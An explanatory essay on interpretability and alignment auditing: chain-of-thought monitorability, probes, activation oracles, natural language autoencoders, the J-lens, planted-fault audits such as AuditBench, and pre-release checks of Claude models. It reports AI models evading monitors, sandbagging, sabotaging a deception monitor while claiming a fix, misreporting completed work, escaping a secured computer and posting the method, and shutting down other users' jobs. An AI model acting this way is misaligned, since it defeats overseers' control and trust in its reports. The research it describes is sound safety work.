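In two tests the gap did not close. One measured whether a patient's opinion influenced the answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in Astra's chain of thought seemed independent of the opinion. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better on Astra than on Sol.

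Monitors that were given only the model's actions and answers also scored higher on Astra overall. Part of this improvement was real, as in the health test, but part was not. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch only because it hid the leaks less skilfully.

Separate tests measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that cannot control the style of its reasoning probably cannot disguise the content either. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, it described a sunlit desk in its reasoning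 and then gave the right answer.

OpenAI also tested Astra without letting it write any reasoning, and it completed far more tasks than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could handle this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that a model must write down its plans to do dangerous tasks, because that argument applies only to tasks too hard for the model to do without written reasoning.

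In adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to do something harmful and avoid detection. Astra could deliberately underperform without monitors detecting it, and in some sabotage tasks it evaded monitors that had access only to its reasoning. Monitors that also had access to its actions caught far more, and a specialised monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, which suggests that its successes are largely limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. The tests show what Astra can do when told to evade monitors, but they are much weaker evidence that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI saw some cases in which it tried merely because it knew about a monitor.

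The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture do not explain the rise in controllability. It found that controllability increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions the claim that Astra's use of "recurrent depth" had little or nothing to do with the loss of monitorability. Recurrent depth means passing information through the same layers several times before choosing a token. A model that uses its 100 layers three times can do 300 calculations in sequence without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues had warned about such designs.

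OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it respected safety and security restrictions more reliably than Sol in alignment tests. But in simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The less of its reasoning a model writes down, the harder it is to know how often it recognises a test without mentioning it, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

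### Linear probes

Activations exist whether or not a model writes anything, so researchers have also tried to read those directly. The simplest tool is a linear probe. It takes one list of activations h, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and an offset b, and checks whether the total is above zero:

flag if w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b > 0

Suppose a model had only three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and an offset of −1. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, so the probe raises a flag. If the second activation were −2, the total would be −0.2 and the probe would not raise a flag.

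Researchers can find a probe's weights from labelled examples. One simple method is to average the activations from texts that have some property and subtract the average from similar texts that lack it. They then test the probe on examples it was not trained on. DeepMind's probe for harmful requests, which outperformed the company's sparse autoencoders, passed a harder version of this test by also working on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

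A probe outputs only a number, so it cannot invent an explanation, but its label can still be wrong. If most of the lies in the training examples come from fiction and most of the true statements come from encyclopedias, the probe may learn to detect fiction instead of lies. Steering, which adds the probe's direction to the model's activations, provides a further check. If the model then behaves as though the property were present, it probably uses that direction, though the probe may still detect other things too.

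Probes use little enough compute to run on every token, but each tests for one property that someone thought of in advance and could find labelled examples of.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer many different questions, asked in ordinary English, about activations it receives as input (Karvonen and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). It is usually a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Researchers insert the activations where the oracle would normally receive the numbers for a word.

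The oracle is trained on questions with known answers. Some are about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from. To check whether the oracle had learned to read activations in general, Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models that had received additional training and that it had never encountered. It had to report information that was in those models' activations but not in the text they were processing.

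That condition is important because activations retain a lot of information about nearby words, so an oracle could reconstruct the passage and base its answer on that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. If a user has just mentioned "my patients" and an oracle reports that a model has identified its user as a doctor, the answer may reveal nothing about what the model inferred. The paper's proposed improvements include training on better conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and tokens at once.

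The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by as much as 10%. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently explained the model's behaviour with an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. The researchers had used a basic training method, which probably made these problems worse.

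*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more careful way to ask the oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". The researchers ask with the two options in both orders and measure how strongly the oracle leans towards each word, so that a preference for the last option roughly cancels out. The oracle's answer could still reflect the text instead of the model's belief.

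An oracle's failure to find a concept is also not good evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots that oracles can acquire in training, where a concept is present in the activations but the oracle does not mention it.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a model's activations in English without anyone having to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives one list of activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and is trained to reconstruct the original numbers. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error, but an NLA uses a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features. The trained NLAs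 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the share of variation preserved, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time and 1 is a perfect copy.

Training an NLA rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't check whether the description is true. Two people could agree that "the fish is late" means Texas and "the fish is early" means California, and they would understand each other, but a listener who didn't know the code wouldn't know they were talking about states. Similarly, some NLAs in early experiments produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be thinking at each point. This made the descriptions readable, but they sound plausible partly because Claude's guesses did.

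*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much those guesses matter, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. When the initial summaries contained only implausible statements, 99.3% of the finished NLA's statements were also implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA. So accurate reconstruction does not show that a description is true.

Anthropic's team had also found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the two copies were not using a code based on exact wording. They could still have been using a code based on meaning, because a coded message such as "the fish is late" means the same in French.

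Editing a description is a better test. Claude Opus 4.6, like the smaller Claude model in the earlier tracing study, seemed to plan the word "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's description, edited related words, and used the reconstructor to turn these edits into a change in activations. In roughly half of the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". If "rabbit" in the description had been an arbitrary code for something else, replacing it with "mouse" would have been unlikely to produce these rhymes.

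In another experiment, the team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a line of code in its instructions offered a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. This edit did not mention the output, but it made odd numbers more common, and did so more effectively than a random change to the activations. The model's original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

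Individual statements in NLA output remain unreliable. They often contain made-up quotations and details, and the rate of false statements did not fall during training. For a text about Korean royal history, the output included a historical source that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often, as were statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens. The team could check these statements against the text, but nobody can check a statement about what a model believes in the same way.

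The researchers tested such statements indirectly by varying how likely Opus 4.6 should be to think it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. In ordinary coding work this happened in 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing tests. It happened in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. An NLA might produce the same pattern just by detecting that a prompt looks like an exam question. But the researchers also added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the NLA's descriptions referred to a test more or less often accordingly. The prompts were the same, so this change had to come from the activations.

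This is good evidence that NLAs detect something real about awareness of being tested, but the percentages cannot be taken literally. In one test about blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage. Checking every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require 5 million tokens of output, at 500 per description, and the researchers consider it impractical to check longer transcripts this way. They mostly use NLAs to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means. Anthropic has used NLAs this way before releasing models.

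### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method that leaves less room for made-up content. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the activations at one layer and lists single words that those activations make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

To build the lens, the team measures how a tiny change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer at the same token and every later one. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. The effect depends on the text, so they average it over 1,000 prompts:

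J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

The lens multiplies an activation h by J and then applies the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every token. Averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one sentence. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

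Each word has its own direction in the activations. The J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

As their main check, the researchers swapped one word's direction for another. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then worked out how many legs it has, and that the "spider" direction did not already contain the answer 8.

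The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They derived the direction for a concept without using the lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to name something it was thinking of, such as a sport, and a swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's top five choices. In the other, the model answered a question with a hidden step, and a swap succeeded if it changed the model's first choice.

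| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Hidden-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside made up only about 6–7% of the concept's variation in the naming experiment and 10–15% in the other, but it produced most of the effect. These experiments answer the objection about invented accounts better than reconstruction scores do, because they test whether the words on the list affect the answer. The lens has also worked outside Anthropic, in a small reproduction on an open model included in the explainer *J-Space*.

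A list of words still needs interpretation. "Fake" might mean that the model suspects a test, or that it is reading about a forged painting. The lens also ranks every word in the vocabulary whatever the activations contain, so it always produces a top ten. In roughly the first third of the network, the results are mostly noise. The basic version can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. When the team swapped countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 attempts worked. Countries did best, and numbers did poorly.

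A more serious limitation is that much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Some information never appeared in the lens. To break lines at the right width, the model had to keep track of each line's length, and it could report the length when asked, but the lens showed no numbers while it was breaking the lines. A harmful habit that worked like this might never appear in the list of words, and removing words from the list would not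 stop it.

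## Testing the methods on models with planted faults

Researchers can't look up whether a released model is hiding something, so they can't confirm what an activation oracle or a list of active neurons suggests, or count what these tools miss. They therefore test the tools on models with known faults. They train an unwanted behaviour into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the investigators find it. This kind of search for unintended goals or behaviours is called an alignment audit. Researchers call the models trained for these tests "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

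### How researchers plant a fault

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used two methods to plant 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One of these behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

In the first, the model learns from examples. A version of Claude without safeguards plays a model with the preference and produces 3,000 conversations that show it. The researchers then train Llama on a mixture of these and 3,000 ordinary conversations, so that it behaves normally the rest of the time.

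In the second, the training data describes the behaviour but contains no examples of it. The researchers generate 40,000 documents about a fictional model, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", whose testers noticed that it had the preference. After training on these documents, Llama behaves as they describe whenever its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

Models trained in either way often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made an audit too easy. The team had a program try many ways of getting the models to confess, and had another model rewrite each confession into a reply that didn't reveal the behaviour. They then trained all the models to imitate the rewritten replies. For half of them, the training also penalised the original confessions, and these models hid the behaviour better. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training, there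 were 56 models.

### The auditing game of March 2025

The best-known test of this kind came a year earlier, when Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with four teams of people. Their model had learned to give reward models whatever they overrated, and to conceal that this was its objective. Reward models are networks that grade answers in place of a person during reinforcement learning, and they make systematic mistakes. One might, for example, give long answers higher marks even when they are no better than short ones.

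Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no access to activations, in which an investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

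This planted fault is somewhat realistic. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model for other researchers to use. They note that exploiting graders is a known problem in leading models, where it contributes to flattery. They also found that the model pursued its objective in cases it had not been trained on, and that the usual black-box methods failed to expose it.

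Still, three successes in four attempts are too few to show how often such audits work. If teams like these succeed at some fixed rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The game also can't show how much interpretability added to the other techniques, because investigators used several together. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the game many times with different tools, and people who have learned the answer can't play again.

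### What an automated investigator found

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh on each audit. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the agent. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most experiments it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

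| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
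| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and no white-box tool matched them even on the models where white-box tools helped most. On models trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference (33.5% with chat alone and 34.4% with the tools). On models with the stronger concealment training, agents with white-box tools did nearly four percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

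In some cases a white-box tool could make a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits. It found the behaviour in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

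Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the team had planted it. None of the white-box tools helped with this model.

### Why the black-box tools did better

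Part of the black-box advantage probably comes from the way the researchers planted the faults. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of audits. These models had just been trained on 40,000 texts about PRISM-4's behaviour, so an investigator who asks for more text may get similar text back. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared with the stronger concealment training. In that hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% in the easiest group.

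The agent also used its tools badly. In two thirds of the audits where it had the plain version of text continuation, it never tried the tool. The helper model solved this by writing and running a varied batch of prompts, which is why the same technique went from no benefit to first place. With white-box tools, the agent often failed to make use of the output. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder gave a strong clue by showing features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

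Other tools misled it. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on them.

These results therefore measure a small model's ability to use the tools as much as the tools themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as agents improve. They also mention a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A model that hides an ability leaves fewer signs in its answers than one that flatters everybody, so the ranking of tools could change with the type of fault.

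### What an alarm is worth

Every AuditBench model had a fault, and the agent was instructed to find one. The benchmark can therefore measure how often an audit misses a fault, but not how often it reports one in a healthy model. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs both numbers.

Take an invented example. One model in 100 has a certain fault. A scan catches 90% of the models that have it, and wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of the models that don't. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

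| | Alarm | Clean scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Models without it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. Healthy models are so much more common that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the faulty ones. Of the 9,415 models with clean scans, 10 are faulty, so a clean scan lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.1%.

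An alarm from this scan is a reason to investigate further, but only a weak reason to cancel a release. If a second scan had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, alarms from both would be right about 77% of the time. Repeating the same scan would add much less evidence, since it would probably make the same mistakes again.

False alarms also accumulate when a developer looks for many faults. Suppose the developer scans for 14 faults, the number of behaviours in AuditBench, and each scan has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. A model with none of these faults would then set off at least one alarm about half the time.

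### An audit that included healthy models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game with three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two versions without that training. In one test, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for signs of deception. The saboteur replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty lists and reported that it had fixed the problem.

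An automated agent put the models through about 2,100 test conversations and tasks, using the settings from Anthropic's real pre-release audits. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in those audits, then had two hours to read the results. He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was one, and gave each healthy model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur.

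The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three. It had correctly marked individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but averaging the scores hid them. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 3, for example, the average is 3.07, barely different from that of a model with no sabotage. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. All five models, including the healthy ones, also behaved erratically more often than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

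Five models are too few to estimate error rates. Catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both healthy models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and one of them stated its hidden goal in its reasoning, so Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit can catch overt sabotage. A saboteur that could tell the conversations were tests might have behaved well in all of them.

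### Later white-box tools

Behavioural evidence was enough to catch these saboteurs. White-box tools are more useful when a model's behaviour is visible but the reason for it is not. Anthropic created such a case by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor could easily notice these habits without working out what connected them.

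Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given natural language autoencoders did better in an audit of this kind than agents with other tools. Some succeeded without access to the model's training data. This matters because a planted fault is much easier to find when the auditor can search the texts used to plant it, and a natural fault may have no such texts. According to Noqta, agents with the autoencoders identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for the alternatives. They still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

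In their November 2026 work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after extra training. They tried this on three kinds of planted fault. Some models had a backdoor, a trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Others had been trained to misbehave on one narrow task and had started misbehaving generally. A third group had picked up a trait from another model's output, although the output didn't mention it. The comparison helped to find the neurons behind the behaviour, and the researchers built auditing methods that use only the model's parameters. They found that the extra training mostly reused functions the neurons already had, so a neuron's label from the original model could help explain the changed model.

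This method needs a copy of the model from just before the fault appeared. A developer has earlier snapshots, but many neurons change for harmless reasons between any two snapshots of ordinary training, and nobody knows which pair to compare.

Shone and Dunlap's unlearning experiments tested 23 public models for knowledge about cyberattacks that training had hidden but not removed, a fault that nobody had planted as a test. The models' accuracy on a standard set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions had fallen towards the level of guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

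The researchers treated the original model's answers as the known truth. The test that exposed the problem used the models' output probabilities, not their activations, so a careful black-box tester who could see those probabilities might have found it too. In the models that scored best on the standard test, the problem came from certain neurons that had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text and added noise that spoiled the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. The researchers did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

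### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

Faults that arise in ordinary training might be much harder to read from a model's activations than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model on a single subject. If every example is about cakes, the model can shift all its activations slightly towards cakes without being penalised, because the training data covers nothing else. The shift may then be visible on any text. Minder and colleagues found something like this in 2025 when they measured the average difference between a model's activations before and after narrow training. After amplifying that difference, they could often tell from the model's output what the training had been about. The method worked less well when they mixed unrelated material into the training data.

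Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection directly. They planted three harmless quirks in two small open models with about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the different versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often when the relevant subject came up. Because the quirk was about equally strong in each version, differences in how easily a tool found it should come from how the model had learned it.

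The most realistic of the seven methods put the quirk into the model's original training. The developers of one of the models, OLMo, have published all of its training data, including pairs of better and worse answers from a late stage of training. The researchers altered some of these pairs, for example by rewriting answers about food to favour Italian dishes, and then repeated the stage. The model therefore learned the quirk along with everything it would normally learn at that stage.

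Quirks planted in this way were often harder to find with activation oracles, steering and two methods that translate activations into words. Quirks that a clean model had learned by imitating a quirky model's answers were generally much harder still to find. This may matter for commercial models, because developers use text from other models in training, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of their main comparison.

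This is good evidence that success on one kind of planted fault doesn't reliably predict success on another, but weaker evidence about how hard natural faults are to find. Even the realistic version used a deliberately designed fault, the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the model.

Some planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to withstand questioning, while a model that picks up a bad habit by accident may not have learned to hide it. Anthropic, for example, noticed the reckless shortcuts of early Mythos Preview versions by monitoring what they did. But developers least need a scan for faults that monitoring already reveals. For faults that a model conceals, the harder AuditBench models are probably the better comparison, though their makers say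 nobody knows which training method best matches how hard future models will be to audit.

### From planted faults to "most model problems"

Amodei's target for 2027 was to detect most model problems reliably. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of audits, a majority, but it was a black-box tool and was allowed ten guesses. It was also tested on 14 behaviours that researchers had thought of. These are not a random sample of what can go wrong in a model, so the success rate doesn't apply to model problems in general.

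The results also vary widely between faults, which an average doesn't show. When the agent could only chat with the model, it recognised excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to agree with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Repeating an audit helps to find faults that a single audit often misses. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of finding a fault, five attempts will all miss it only 3% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the method never finds the fault. It also produces more suspicions to check, up to 160 from 16 audits with ten guesses each.

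If the invented scan caught 58% of faults instead of 90%, with the same 5% of false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.4%. If it caught 22%, the average for the hardest AuditBench models, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 0.8%, and a developer deciding whether to release the model would learn very little from it.

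## What inspections before release have found and missed

A developer examining its own new model has no planted fault to check its conclusions against, but it still has to decide whether to release the model. Anthropic has used interpretability in such decisions since 2025, and some events after the releases provide a partial check on its conclusions.

### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

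If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated their behavioural tests. The model misbehaved somewhat more often on some of the tests, which suggested that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising them as tests.

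In February 2026, Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and also used activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate particular behaviours. Its case studies included instances where the model misreported results from software tools or unexpectedly switched languages. Testing showed that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and sometimes took risky actions on a computer without asking. Anthropic judged neither problem serious enough to affect its decision about release.

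Interpretability helped to explain the model's odd behaviour, but that decision rested mainly on capability tests and expert judgement. Specialist teams reported on the model's abilities in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and an internal review team criticised their report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy then chose the level of safeguards. For AI research, where the standard tests had become nearly too easy for the model, part of the evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully replace a junior researcher.

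### Suppressing test awareness in Mythos Preview

For the suppression experiment, according to the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used a program to write pairs of prompts that differed only in whether an agent recognises a test. The researchers used the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt as a direction for test awareness. They made a second direction from prompts about whether anyone monitors a model's output, and a third from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed.

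They then subtracted a little of one direction from the model's activations at every layer while an automated auditor put the model through simulated conversations. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, the altered list is

h′ = h − 0.1v

The researchers scaled the vector v to match the average length of the activations in the middle of the network. Longer vectors made the model's output odd or incoherent. Because any interference might change a model's behaviour, they also tried directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

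With test awareness suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Attempts to gain power or avoid shutdown changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without interference.

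This is moderately strong evidence against the worst case, in which the model's good behaviour is an act it puts on for testers. If it were, the experiment should have exposed something more serious than a few extra harmful answers. But the researchers could only suppress the directions they had found, at a strength low enough to keep the model coherent, so the model may still have had some ability to recognise tests. The increase in harmful answers is also hard to interpret, because suspecting a test and suspecting a user's motives may use some of the same activations, in which case suppressing one would weaken the other. The comparison with trains doesn't resolve this, since it only shows that interference in general does not have the same effect.

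Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, with slightly different scenarios from those in its main results. The experiment also covered only situations that an automated auditor can simulate, which excludes those where the most serious problems with Mythos Preview appeared.

### How often the model suspected a test without writing so

Anthropic also tried to measure how often Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested. Just before each reply, the researchers applied an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in English as a natural language autoencoder does. Another model checked the descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview took the situation to be a test. The researchers left out conversations that openly mentioned testing.

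The inspection found no awareness of being evaluated in 83.0% of the model's turns and unclear signs of it in 9.4%. The other 7.6% showed awareness, and in most of those the model had not written anything about it. In one conversation, a simulated customer of an illegal online marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation.

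The share depends heavily on whether one counts turns, conversations or full investigations. Unwritten awareness appeared in about 29% of conversations. It appeared in more than half of investigations, which can each contain several conversations, partly because the auditor sometimes discussed the test openly at the end. The card's summary of key findings gives only the 29% figure.

As a control, the researchers checked about 2,700 turns from 465 real coding sessions inside the company and found signs of test awareness in seven turns, or about 0.3%. The verbalizer therefore doesn't indicate test awareness for every input. The control is less informative about the hardest cases, because few real coding sessions involve anything as dramatic as buying uranium. Anthropic notes that false suspicions could be more common in higher-stakes real situations.

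The researchers also built a simple probe for the same property. It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of the two must be measuring the property badly.

Anthropic concluded that 29% was low enough, together with its other evidence, for it to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme cases. But nobody knows how often the verbalizer misses awareness, so the model may also have recognised the test in some of the remaining 71% of conversations. Awareness was also especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes work with a lot of autonomy, and the discovery of wrongdoing, where a developer most needs to know how the model would behave if it thought the events were real. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others, which is somewhat reassuring, though the scenarios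 differ in many other ways too.

### What the 24-hour check missed

The review that preceded internal use of Mythos Preview included the suppression experiment. Its other parts, all of them quick, included:

- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards or was hiding dangerous abilities;
- a replay of a week of real requests from the company's coding agents;
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own parameters or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

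The model refused to steal anything, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about malicious instructions it had received. The check also found milder problems. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes falsely claimed to have carried out steps or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

Anthropic confirms that this check missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. In one incident, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful.

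In a later review, Anthropic blamed the check's design as well as its length. The automated auditor is poor at simulating the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred, and the 24-hour limit led testers to concentrate on blatant failures. Even a much longer check would have missed the rarest behaviour. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. At a rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing one, by the rule of three, and would have about a 10% chance with 100,000 sessions.

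Other warning signs were more common. During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It gained more access than intended in about 0.2%. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand episodes, and at that last rate, 300,000 episodes would include about 600 cases. The company had noticed related behaviour before it gave the model to staff, but says it was unclear how this would carry over to real use.

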